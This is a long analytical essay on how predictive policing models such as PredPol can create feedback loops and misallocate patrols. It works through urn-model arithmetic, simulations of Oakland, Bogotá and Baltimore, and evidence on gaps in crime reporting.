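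Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures from Oakland, using the estimates of drug use as true daily crime rates. They first compared the busiest area in the police records, which had a rate of 3.69, with the second busiest, which had a rate of 2.82. They then compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had a rate of 2.36 but only seven past incidents. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They ran each simulation 1,000 times for 1,000 days. When discoveries were the only data, the simulations in both comparisons moved towards sending the officer to the busiest area every day, although its correct share of patrols was 56.7 percent in the first comparison and 61.0 percent in the second.

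### Adding accurate reports from residents

Most police data also includes reported incidents. Ensign and colleagues therefore added reports from both areas every day, again at the true crime rates. The weights of discoveries and reports add up to 1.

With equal weights and the rates for Oakland's two busiest areas, reports add 0.5 × 3.69 = 1.845 records a day in the first area and 0.5 × 2.82 = 1.41 in the second. On days when the officer visits an area, discoveries add the same amount again. If x is the first area's share of visits, the expected additions per day are therefore 1.845(1 + x) in the first area and 1.41(2 − x) in the second. The split stops changing when the first area's share of new records equals its share of visits:

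x = 1.845(1 + x) / [1.845(1 + x) + 1.41(2 − x)]

Multiplying out gives

0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0

The solutions are 0.599 and −7.08, and only the first is a possible share. The busiest area gets 59.9 percent of visits, compared with a correct share of 56.7 percent. Accurate reports have turned a complete takeover into an error of about three percentage points. (The approximate formula in the paper gives about 65 percent here, which makes the error look almost three times as large.)

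The same calculation with other weights shows when discoveries become a serious problem.

| Weight of discoveries | Discoveries as a share of new records | Visits to the busiest area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 34% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 61% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 83% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The error stays small until discoveries make up more than half of the records. If police on the scene discover about 6 percent of recorded crime, as in the earlier estimate, a model trained on all crime would be close to the second row of the table. A model trained on drug possession would be near the bottom.

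This reassuring result depends on dividing visits in proportion to the records. The Los Angeles system instead sent officers to the highest-ranked cells, which is riskier in that an early lead in records can become permanent. Suppose the officer always goes to the area with more records, and the area with less crime starts ahead. With equal weights, that area gains 2.82 records a day from reports and discoveries together. The other area gains only 1.845, all from reports, so it never catches up and the officer never visits it, even though residents in both areas report crime accurately.

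For the area with more crime to overtake the other, reports would need a weight of more than 76 percent. At 76 percent, discoveries make up about 12 percent of new records. If the true rates are as close as 11 and 10, discoveries can keep the area with less crime ranked first even when they make up only 5 percent of new records. In a real city, random variation would sometimes reverse the order of two such areas. Still, a small proportion of discoveries can do more harm in a system that ranks places than in one that divides patrols between them.

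### Discounting discoveries where officers go most

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's software. With two areas, the force keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of visits. If 90 percent of visits are to the first area, the force discards 90 percent of the discoveries there and 10 percent of those in the second area.

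Suppose an officer spends 90 of 100 days in the first area and the other 10 in the second, and discovers a crime on half the days in each. The raw records contain 45 crimes from the first area and 5 from the second. After the discards, about 4.5 remain from each, which matches the equal crime rates.

Survey researchers solve the same problem with weights. If they interview some kinds of household more often than others, they divide each answer by the probability of selecting that household, a method known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In the example, 45 divided by 0.9 and 5 divided by 0.1 both give 50. Weighting uses all 50 records, whereas discarding leaves about nine. But each discovery in the rarely visited area counts nine times as much as one in the other, so a single lucky search can change the estimate a lot.

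When the data also includes residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues discard only discoveries. They also give full weight to reports from the area without a patrol. In their simulations, the corrected urns appeared to settle at the right shares, whether or not the data included reports.

They then tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, using a 180-day window of Oakland data and sending the officer to each area with a probability proportional to its predicted rate. Over 300 simulated years without the correction, the shares varied widely and did not settle at the correct values. With the correction, they fluctuated noisily around the correct values. Adding reports without the correction did not appear to solve the problem for PredPol's algorithm.

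To use this method, a real department would have to record whether each incident was reported or discovered, information that the Los Angeles model did not have. It would also need to know how likely a patrol was in each place. Southwest had about 1,500 cells and only twenty boxes, so most cells had almost no chance of getting a box on a given day. Weighting cannot correct for missing discoveries in places that officers never visit, so the department would also have to send some patrols at random to low-scoring cells.

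The correction also removes only the effect of how often officers visit. If officers search twice as many people per hour in one neighbourhood as in another, they will discover more offences per visit there, and the corrected data will still show more crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered and reported incidents do not follow the true crime rates. This limitation is serious in Oakland, where arrests were much more concentrated than estimated drug use.

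### Simulations with many cells

The loop can also appear on a full map with no uneven history. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered simulated crimes at random over 1,600 cells, so that no cell was truly riskier than another. Police recorded about 30 percent of crimes at first, and then a larger share in cells where PredPol's algorithm predicted more crime. The recorded crimes began to form hot spots within ten simulated days, and by day 48 the cells had separated into a heavily policed group and a largely unpoliced one. Some cells had a few more crimes by chance, so they received more police, who then kept recording more crimes there.

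In one variation, patrols had no effect on recording, and the algorithm usually identified the crimes as random background. In another, the normal recording rate was higher and patrols raised it less, and the cells did not split into two groups. Patrols must therefore increase recording substantially for the algorithm to create hot spots where none exist.

The feedback loop may also need a lot of crime. One simulation had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell. In Southwest Los Angeles, the cells that the model picked had about one crime per hundred cells per shift. When Chapman and colleagues used more realistic numbers, based on police data from Hackney in London, the loop was weaker, but the records also had little relation to the simulated crimes, and they consider the test inconclusive about feedback.

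*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) varied the assumptions more systematically. Its model sent extra police to the 50 highest-scoring cells, where officers discovered 80 to 100 percent of incidents, compared with 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. The study simulated 105 combinations of these discovery rates and the distance over which a patrol had an effect. It measured unfairness as the average relative difference between districts in how heavily the model policed them. Across all the combinations, this difference rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end.

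A test on the first day would have found almost nothing wrong. Semsar and colleagues saw a similar change in their simulation of Baltimore, where patrols were spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day. The European Union's rights agency, FRA, recommends assessing predictive policing algorithms before deployment and regularly afterward.

The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in unfairness between the combinations, while the rate inside them explained only 5 percent. This suggests leaving some officers outside the marked cells, which would also supply the data that Ensign and colleagues' correction needs. But the simulated police discovered fewer incidents overall under the fairest settings. The simulation was not checked against a real police force, and it assumed a gap in discovery rates between marked cells and the rest that is far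 too large for burglary, which householders themselves report.

### PredPol's replies

PredPol's main answer to the Oakland study was that the company used neither drug offences nor arrests as data. Ferguson defended PredPol on this point in *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (The Appeal, 2018), writing that the company left such data out because it knew the results would be discriminatory, and that Oakland did not use PredPol. He therefore called the study hypothetical, but agreed that a system trained on Oakland's drug arrests would discriminate.

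The objection about arrests is weaker than the one about drugs. Lum and Isaac's data included incidents that had not led to an arrest, and HRDAG considers it very similar to the type of data PredPol used. Removing arrests from drug possession data would not help much anyway, because officers also discover most of the possession incidents that do not lead to an arrest.

The company or a customer could reverse the choice to exclude drug crime. According to Isaac, journalists obtained emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime, along with burglary, robbery and assault. Lum and Isaac write in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that the police in Hamden, Connecticut, asked vendors for forecasts of drug and gang activity. A team led by Mohler won prizes in a federal forecasting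 contest whose "street crime" category included drug offences. Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before its police department cancelled the purchase.

The same article mentions that police in Kent used PredPol to forecast nuisance crimes, whose records often depend on whether an officer decides to act. Records of offences that officers find through stop and search have a similar weakness. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns of feedback from such discoveries in its assessment of British hot spot mapping. It gives a West Midlands Police knife crime model as an example of this mapping. So the company's reply is a good defence of a system that forecasts only burglary and car crime, but it doesn't cover every use of the same algorithm.

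A second reply is that patrols deter crime. Brantingham and colleagues argue that police presence removes opportunities for crime, even without contact with offenders, and that the effect continues for a while after the police leave. If so, patrols should lower the number of crimes in a box and make it less likely to be chosen for another patrol. Neither Lum and Isaac's simulation nor the urn model includes this effect.

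Which effect is stronger depends on the offence. Recorded crime in a box falls if the patrol prevents a larger proportion of crimes than it adds to the records. In the Los Angeles trial, crime was an estimated 7.4 percent lower on days with the model's map, at average patrol times. To cancel that drop, the share of crimes recorded would have to rise by 8 percent, for example from 50 to 54 percent of burglaries. A patrol car is unlikely to raise the share that much, because most burglary records come from residents' calls.

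Extra patrols can increase records of drug possession even when they deter some of it. Suppose police normally record one possession offence in 200, and extra patrols raise this to one in 100. Even if the patrols also deter 10 percent of offences, records rise by 80 percent. With the same patrols and model, deterrence can therefore stop the feedback loop for burglary but fail to stop it for drug possession.

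PredPol founder Brantingham and his colleagues also grant that reported crime may create a feedback loop, but argue that it would send officers to places where residents ask for help. This is a fair answer to the charge that patrols create their own evidence if patrols do not affect who calls, though they may slightly. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 percent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5 percent increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts, and an effect of that size would add little to the loop.

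Officers can also alter reported crimes when they write them down. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, PredPol co-founder Brantingham distinguishes four ways in which police learn of a crime: someone reports it, officers notice traces such as a broken window, they catch the offender in the act, or they find evidence during an unrelated stop. In the first two cases, officers mostly deal with a victim, and a prejudiced officer may downgrade a burglary to vandalism. In the other two, they deal with a suspect, and prejudice may lead them to record a more serious crime than occurred. Brantingham expects downgrading to be more common because most records come from the public. It would lower the scores of the victims' neighbourhoods and bring them fewer patrols.

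To see how much such errors matter, Brantingham simulated about 600 crimes in one place, randomly removed or added between 2 and 20 percent of them, and refitted the model. Removing up to 20 percent changed the estimates only slightly more than they already varied between unbiased simulations. He was more concerned about the effect of adding crimes once the additions exceeded 5 percent. He notes that he did not simulate the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac studied, and that errors clustered in time might have a larger effect.

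Comparing recording errors with random variation can also understate their effect. Random variation raises the count in some cells and lowers it in others, so it largely cancels out across a neighbourhood. But if officers downgrade one burglary in ten throughout a neighbourhood, the scores of all its cells fall together. The neighbourhood could then lose several of its twenty boxes, even if the error is too small to notice in any single cell.

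## Bias when the data are victims' reports

A crime the victim never reports has the same effect on the map as one an officer leaves out, because the model has no record of either. PredPol's decision to exclude arrests and drug offences does not help with unreported crimes. Azavea, which made a competing product called HunchLab, also said its data came from victims' reports rather than arrests. Using such data removes most of the feedback from officers' own discoveries, but it makes the forecast depend on who calls the police.

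Suppose one area has 10 burglaries in a month and its residents report 20 percent of them, while another has 5 and its residents report 50 percent. On average, the police will have 2 records from the first area and 2.5 from the second, so the model ranks the safer area as higher risk. The order reverses whenever the reporting rates differ by a larger factor than the crime levels (here, a factor of 2.5 against a factor of 2). If the department divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first area would get 44 percent of them although it had 67 percent of the crime. Its police-to-crime ratio (its share of patrols divided by its share of crime) would be 0.67, compared with 1.67 in the second area.

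Low reporting also makes triggering harder to detect. The model can detect that one burglary led to another only if both are recorded. If victims decide independently whether to call, the police hear of both burglaries in 25 percent of cases in the second area, but in only 4 percent in the first. An unreported break-in also does not raise the cell's score, however high the risk to the neighbours.

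### The Bogotá simulation

To find out how much this matters across a whole city, Akpinar and colleagues needed reporting rates for individual districts, which few surveys provide. They used a survey from Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 randomly chosen residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

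Usme had half as many victims per resident as Usaquén but more police reports. In Usaquén, 18 percent of residents were victims, the highest share in the city, but only 13 percent of those victims reported the crime to the police, the lowest share in the city. In Usme, 9 percent of residents were victims and 33 percent of them reported it. This amounts to 3.0 reports per 100 residents in Usme and 2.3 in Usaquén.

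The researchers then simulated crime in the city:

1. A self-exciting point process generated six years of crimes. Its background rate was highest around 14 points spread over the map.
2. They deleted crimes at random until each district had the number implied by its population and its share of victims, scaled down to a fortieth to save computing time. The remaining crimes were the "true" ones.
3. They made a second set of data by deleting more crimes, so that each district kept only the share that its victims report.
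4. They fitted one model to all the true crimes and another to the reported ones, using about four years of data. For each of the next 189 days, each model chose the 50 highest-scoring cells as boxes. The cells were a kilometre a side, and the boxes covered about 5.7 percent of the city.

Over 50 runs, they compared the boxes each model chose with the 50 cells that truly had the highest expected crime. The model trained on complete data put about the right number of boxes in every district. The model trained only on reported crimes moved boxes from districts with low reporting to districts with high reporting. In Usaquén, it chose 20.4 percent of the correct number. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims report, it chose 126.1 percent, or an average of 3.3 boxes too many per day. Antonio Nariño and Puente Aranda also received too many, while Rafael Uribe Uribe and Engativá received too few.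 In Tunjuelito, where the reporting rate was close to the average, the two models chose similar numbers.

Akpinar and colleagues also looked at how much true crime a cell needed before it got a box. With complete data, the minimum was around 0.5 expected crimes a day in all districts that regularly had boxes. With reported crimes only, it varied widely:

| District | Victims who report | Lowest true crime rate in a box |
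|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |

A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe thus needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get the same attention.

The results were much the same with a far simpler model, a moving average of each cell's daily crime counts that counted recent days more heavily. This is not surprising, since both models essentially add up past records and give less weight to the older ones. A police force is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by buying different forecasting software that uses the same records.

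The simulation is a best case in one respect, because the researchers fitted a model with nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. Missing reports were therefore almost the only source of error. A real department's model will also be wrong about how crime spreads, which will add to the error from missing reports.

The size of the effect may be different in a real system, though. The survey's reporting rates combine all types of crime, and the mix of crimes varies between districts. Burglaries and thefts make up an unusually large share of crime in Usaquén, which Akpinar and colleagues think may partly explain why so few victims there report. A system that forecast only burglary would avoid any part of the reporting gap that comes from differences in the mix of crimes. The simulation also assumed that patrols don't affect crime or people's willingness to call the police.

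The errors also did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén, which had a low reporting rate, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, although it includes some poor neighbourhoods. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low rate, at 17 percent. The districts with too many boxes included middle-class Antonio Nariño and Kennedy, which is working-class and poor. The survey data did not allow a comparison by race.

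### Who reports crime in the United States

One might expect Black Americans to report less crime because they have more reason to distrust the police. National figures do not show this. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give the share of violent crimes that reached the police, according to the federal government's National Crime Victimization Survey:

| Victims | 2023 | 2024 |
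|---|---|---|
| White | 41.9% | 48.0% |
| Black | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| Hispanic | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 29.3% | 40.1% |

Brantingham cites an older federal report in which White victims also reported less often than Black and Hispanic victims. Akpinar and colleagues cite another study, in which the police heard of 44 percent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, but 25 to 33 percent of assaults involving other racial combinations of offender and victim. If these averages held in every city, unequal reporting would make Black neighbourhoods look somewhat more dangerous than White ones with the same amount of violence, and Black neighbourhoods would get more patrols as a result.

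*Declines in victims calling the police in 21st-century America* (2024) compares 52 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2015. Averaged over all of them, minority and White victims were often about equally likely to call the police. But in areas with larger Black or immigrant populations, minority victims were less likely to call than White victims. Reporting of property crime also fell faster in areas with more immigrants, which matters for systems that forecast burglary and theft.

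Whether a crime is reported can depend on the neighbourhood as well as the victim. Earlier research had found less reporting in areas with many immigrants, according to *Victims' crime reports and institutional avoidance*, a conference paper from August 2026. The criminologists Min Xie and Eric Baumer studied this using 19,225 violent crimes from the federal survey, and Xie told Journalist's Resource that their findings apply to everyone in such neighbourhoods, whether Latino, White or Black. The evidence on poverty is less consistent. One study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims in disadvantaged neighbourhoods reported fewer simple assaults, but it found no such link for robbery or aggravated assault.

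Whether city or suburban residents report a larger share of crimes can depend on the type of crime. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, found that city residents reported a smaller share of violent crimes than suburban residents (38 against 43 percent) but a larger share of robberies (63 against 49 percent). Reporting rates for burglary and trespassing were nearly identical, at 42 percent in cities, 43 percent in suburbs and 44 percent in rural areas. This is mildly reassuring for burglary forecasts, but the comparison cannot show differences between neighbourhoods of the same city.

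Reporting rates differ much more between offences. In 2024, the police heard of 75 percent of car thefts, 41 percent of burglaries and 25 percent of other household thefts, a category that includes thefts from cars. The Los Angeles model gave all its offences the same weight. At these rates, four car thefts in a cell would produce three records, while four thefts from cars would produce one.

### When people stop calling

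Reporting also depends on how the police behave. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that residents' willingness to report crime depends more on whether they see the police as just than on whether they see them as effective. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which people the police had approached, for example in a stop, were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were Black or poor. In Milwaukee, calls to the police fell sharply after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man, with the largest drop in Black neighbourhoods.

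If heavy patrols lead to many stops, they may therefore reduce reporting in the boxes. The scores would then fall and the patrols would move elsewhere, the opposite of the feedback loop from drug arrests. The patrols would leave because residents had stopped reporting burglaries, not because there were fewer of them.

A fall in the reporting rate can also hide a rise in crime. Secure Communities, an American federal programme, involved local police in identifying unauthorised immigrants. Hispanic people became 30 percent less likely to report crimes after it began, according to a study by Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst, which the National Bureau of Economic Research summarises in *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*. A more recent version of the study, *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), finds that offending against Hispanic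 people rose as their reporting rate fell, while the number of reported crimes stayed the same. It estimates that a 10 percent drop in reporting increases offending by 7.9 percent.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 crimes and residents report 50. If the reporting rate falls from 50 to 45 percent while crimes rise to about 108, the police receive about 49 reports. A model using these reports would slightly lower the neighbourhood's scores just as its residents needed more protection. A similar change may be under way now, though the evidence cited here is a warning rather than a measurement. In August 2026 the district attorney of Harris County, which includes much of Houston, warned that fear of immigration enforcement could keep undocumented victims and witnesses from going to the police (Addison and Graham, 2026, *Fear of reporting crime raises public safety concerns among Houston immigrant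 community*).

### Errors in recording

When a victim does call, an officer may downgrade the crime out of prejudice, but also for other reasons. Brantingham mentions, as do Akpinar and colleagues, that police sometimes discourage complaints or relabel crimes to improve their statistics. For instance, relabelling a burglary as vandalism removes it from the FBI's count of major crimes.

Brantingham's simulation of such errors used a background rate of 0.5, a θ of 0.6 and an ω of 5 per day. He fitted the model five times for each level of error and compared the results with the chance variation between five sets of unbiased data. The three parameters reacted differently:

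| Parameter | Effect of removing crimes | Effect of adding crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate (μ) | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Amount of triggering (θ) | Rose slightly at 2 to 5 percent, then fell | Fell |
| Speed of decay (ω) | Irregular | Irregular, mostly rose |

His thresholds, about 20 percent for removed crimes and 5 percent for added ones, are roughly the levels at which the average estimate moved by more than one standard deviation of the unbiased results. The exception was a small shift in ω when he removed 2 percent. (Semsar and colleagues give the threshold for added crimes as 10 percent, the next level he tested.) He had expected extra crimes to increase θ, but because he scattered them at random, they filled the gaps between clusters and made triggering look weaker. Real upgrading would probably cluster where officers were making stops, and could make triggering look stronger.

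These thresholds are a poor guide to which cells get a box, because, as Brantingham points out, that depends on how the cells rank. A cell that is always near the top will keep its box despite considerable downgrading, but a cell in twentieth place can lose its box after a small error.

The errors Brantingham tested are also small compared with differences in reporting. He removed at most 20 percent of the records, but police in Usaquén have 54 percent fewer records than they would if victims there reported as often as victims in Kennedy.

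### Why a survey cannot easily correct the map

Dividing each cell's predicted rate by the local reporting rate only partly corrected the bias in Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá, even though the district reporting rates they used were exactly right for the simulation. The number of boxes in each district moved closer to the correct one, but the boxes were often in the wrong cells. In Usaquén, cells needed visibly less crime to get a box than they did with complete data. In Engativá, the minimum amount of crime needed to get a box was further from the correct level than before the correction.

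Correcting for under-reporting multiplies the count in every cell of a district by the same number, which magnifies chance differences in how many victims reported. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have 30 crimes. If victims report 13 percent of crimes, the police expect about four reports from each cell, but could easily get two from one and six from the other. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 15 and 46 crimes, so the police may patrol the second cell instead of one that really has 40.

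A better correction would need a reporting rate for every cell, but surveys are far too small to provide one. If Bogotá's 10,000 respondents were spread evenly, each district would have about 526, of whom about 60 would typically be victims. An estimated reporting rate of 22 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the districts with the highest rates from those with the lowest, but not to distinguish most of those in between. The chamber of commerce would need more than 400,000 interviews to get the same precision in each of the grid's nearly 900 cells. If the cells were 150 metres wide, as in the Los Angeles trial, many would not have enough residents to interview.

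The American survey is larger but covers the whole country, and its estimates can be unstable. According to Tapp and Coen, the reporting rate for robbery rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in 2024, while the rate for rape and sexual assault fell from 46 to 24 percent. Both changes were statistically significant, but victims' habits are unlikely to have changed so much in one year. A department with 100 recorded robberies would estimate a true total of 236 using the 2023 rate and 136 using the 2024 rate.

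In 2024 these figures came from only half of the usual sample, because the government was testing a new questionnaire on the other half. The share of selected people who answered has also fallen, from nearly 90 percent in 1993 to about 49 percent in 2024, the lowest ever (Lohr 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). The published margins of error do not account for any differences between people who answer and people who refuse. If people who avoid the police also avoid government interviewers, the survey will overstate how often victims report crimes, probably most where trust is lowest.

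Surveys also tend to classify crimes by where the victim lives. In Wang and Thompson's figures, for example, a phone stolen downtown from a suburban resident counts as a suburban theft. A patrol map needs the reporting rate for crimes committed downtown, wherever the victims live. Wang and Thompson also pooled four years of interviews to get reliable estimates, and this pooling would blur a sudden change such as the one in Milwaukee.

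*Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) points out that an observed count does not determine both the true count and the probability of reporting. Two reports can mean ten crimes at a 20 percent reporting rate or four at 50 percent. Police records alone cannot show which is correct, so without a survey, any method that chooses between them must add an assumption.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* has the more modest aim of finding areas to investigate. It divides Mexico City into 1,058 areas and uses 1.8 million crime records to match areas with similar patterns, such as when crimes occur. It then flags areas whose records differ from those of their closest matches. The difference may come from under-reporting, but also from land use, policing or a real difference in crime. Because the matches come from the same records,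 the method could miss a group of similar neighbourhoods that all under-report in the same way.

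## How the model compares with ordinary hot spot maps

A department that gave up PredPol would probably go back to hot spot maps drawn from the same biased crime records. The disparities described so far therefore count against the point process only if an ordinary map would produce smaller ones.

Earlier work had suggested that the choice of model matters little. In the Bogotá simulation, a simple moving average misplaced boxes in much the same way as the point process, and Lum and Isaac expected any reasonable model to reproduce the pattern in Oakland's drug records. Semsar and colleagues compared models directly over time by running PredPol's published formula and two ordinary hot spot maps on the same crimes in Baltimore, where police began using predictive policing around 2018.

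### The Baltimore simulation

The ordinary maps were kernel density maps, made by placing a bell-shaped hill on each past crime and adding up the hills. One used the past month of crimes, which the researchers consider closest to normal hot spots policing. The other used the past year, to match the data used by the point process. Unlike the point process, a density map gives every crime in its window the same weight.

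Each simulated day had four steps:

1. The method predicted from the records how crime would be spread over the city. On the first day, 1 January 2019, the records contained every crime in the city's data for the previous year.
2. The program assigned officers at random, in proportion to the predicted risk.
3. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood that day. With k officers the chance was 1 − 0.5^k, so two officers detected 75 percent of crimes.
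4. The program added the detected crimes to the records, along with any that residents reported.

The city had either 40 or 400 officers, residents reported either 40 percent of crimes or none, and the data covered either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. The researchers ran each method 20 times in each of the eight combinations, with each run lasting 300 days.

Accuracy was the share of crimes that officers detected. Racial disparity was the difference between Black and White neighbourhoods, both in their average share of officers and in their average police-to-crime ratio. A neighbourhood counted as Black or White according to its largest racial group. The Gini coefficient measured inequality between individual neighbourhoods. It is 0 if all have the same number of officers and close to 1 if one neighbourhood has them all.

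The point process was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings and the smallest gap in police-to-crime ratio in six. It also spread officers most evenly between neighbourhoods in six settings, while the one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

These counts do not show how large the differences were. The researchers also averaged them over reporting rates from 0 to 60 percent:

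| Point process compared with | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes detected | 27.5% more | 4.6% more |
| Inequality in officers between neighbourhoods | 11.5% lower | 0.3% lower |
| Racial gap in police share | 5.0% smaller | 11.6% smaller |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 5.3% smaller | 9.7% smaller |

Most of the point process's advantage in accuracy over the one-month map comes from using a year of data. The one-year map, which has no triggering, detected 23 percent more crimes than the one-month map and was almost as even between neighbourhoods as the point process. The point process's racial gap was about a tenth smaller than the one-year map's, a modest advantage.

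The accuracy measure also favours spreading officers out. Suppose one neighbourhood has ten crimes and another has six. Two officers in the first would detect 7.5 crimes on average, while one officer in each would detect a total of 8 (5 + 3). This helps explain why accuracy and evenness between neighbourhoods were so closely related in the results. Accuracy had no consistent relationship with the racial gap.

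### Changes over the 300 days

The averages favour the point process partly because every method started with complete records. Over time, the patrols increasingly determined what the records contained, and the results got worse in many settings:

| Settings, out of eight, in which the trend was worse | Point process | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
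| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Inequality in police allocation between neighbourhoods changed more than twice as fast under the point process as under the one-year map. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. A department that has used the point process for years may therefore be worse off than the 300-day average suggests, though Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation long enough to test this.

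Much of the difference is probably due to how far back each method's data goes. After 30 days, the one-month map contains only crimes recorded under the simulated patrols. The one-year map still has 335 days of the original, complete records at that point, and about 65 days of them on day 300. The point process also uses a year of data, but triggering makes its patrols respond to new detections more quickly.

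### Which neighbourhoods gained officers

The point process tended to shift officers towards Black neighbourhoods over the 300 days when it used data on aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. This is probably because White neighbourhoods had a much larger share of all crimes than of aggravated assaults. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations.

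The methods also differed in which neighbourhoods they over-policed. When the data covered all crimes, all but two of the neighbourhoods that the point process most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. For the one-month map, only two of six were White, and for the one-year map, one of four. These lists cover only the three most over-policed neighbourhoods in each of four settings, so small changes could alter them. Still, the methods placed officers differently from the first day, before any feedback. One difference is that a density map, unlike PredPol's formula, spreads a crime's influence across neighbourhood borders.

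The researchers' measure of the racial gap does not show such shifts, because it ignores which group has the larger police share. Suppose Black neighbourhoods start with an average police share 4 points higher than White neighbourhoods, and the difference shifts steadily until White neighbourhoods are 4 points higher. The gap falls from 4 to 0, then rises back to 4. Its average is 2 and its overall trend is flat, the same as in a city where Black neighbourhoods are 2 points higher every day. Averaging the signed difference would not solve the problem, because the average would be 0 and the city would appear to have no disparity.

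If the simulation stops while the racial gap is shrinking towards zero, the trend looks like an improvement. In every setting where the gap narrowed, officers were moving towards the group that started with fewer of them. The researchers expect that many of these gaps would have reversed and widened again in a longer run. A useful audit would therefore report each group's share of patrols over time as well as the size of the gap.

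Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, also found reversals in Baltimore, but their evidence is weak. They trained a neural network on each month's crimes to generate 60 patrol locations, then divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for White residents. The average ratio was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019. The 2019 average is so large because the network placed almost no patrols near White residents in some months, which made the denominator nearly zero. The average difference between the two detection rates was only 1.6 percentage points. In a separate test with the same year, number of officers and detection radius, the ratio was 0.08, which is in the opposite direction. Such large swings may be due more to the network's training than to crime in Baltimore.

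### What the simulation assumes

Semsar and colleagues treat Baltimore's police data as a complete record of crime, so any bias in the data also affects their measure of fairness. Suppose Black and White neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime but, because of past policing, 60 percent of recorded crimes are in Black neighbourhoods. Sending 60 percent of officers there gives a police-to-crime ratio of 1 according to the records, which looks fair. Measured against actual crime, the ratio is 1.2 in Black neighbourhoods and 0.8 in White ones.

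The simulation also applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and type of crime, which excludes the bias that appeared in Bogotá. The comparison therefore cannot show which method that bias would affect most.

Patrols in the simulation never prevent crime, but they greatly increase the share of crimes recorded. With a reporting rate of 40 percent, adding one officer to a neighbourhood that had none raises that share from 40 to 70 percent, if detections and reports are independent. In the earlier example, even a rise from 50 to 54 percent seemed unlikely for burglary. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the feedback loop for a system that forecasts burglary and car crime. Leaving out deterrence may also affect the comparison between methods, because the method that reacts fastest to new detections would also react fastest to a fall in crime.

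All eight settings use the same city and the same 300 days of crimes. Repeating each simulation 20 times reduces the effect of chance on where officers go and what they detect, but it doesn't test whether the methods would rank the same in another city or year.

### The model, the data and the limit on patrols

Chapman and colleagues blame the theory behind PredPol, which is that crime follows opportunity. They think theories that trace crime to causes such as poverty or psychology imply a more random pattern. Their main evidence is the simulation in which PredPol's algorithm produced hot spots from randomly scattered crimes. In another version, 32 of the 1,600 cells began with about twice as many crimes as the others, and all later crimes were random. The algorithm quickly reinforced the initial difference.

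Semsar and colleagues object that this experiment sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas. With that limit, ten areas would receive all the police even if the model estimated the same risk for every area, and hot spots could develop as a result.

However, Chapman and colleagues describe a gradual response. The chance that police recorded a crime rose with the cell's score, from no increase at two or more standard deviations below the average to the maximum increase at two or more above it. This can have a similar effect to a fixed limit because standard deviations are relative. If the average score is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a cell with a score of 10.2 gets the maximum increase and a cell with 9.8 gets none, although their predicted rates differ by only 4 percent. The objection is therefore right that the patrol rule can turn small differences into large ones, though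 it is wrong about the details.

A better argument against blaming the theory is that the effect disappeared when patrols did not influence crime recording. The researchers concluded that the reinforcement came from sending police where the algorithm predicted crime. Runaway feedback can also occur without triggering, as it does in the urn model. To show that PredPol's theory causes the problem, the researchers would also have had to run a model without triggering under the same patrol rule, as the Baltimore study did. In that study, density maps also concentrated patrols over time in many settings.

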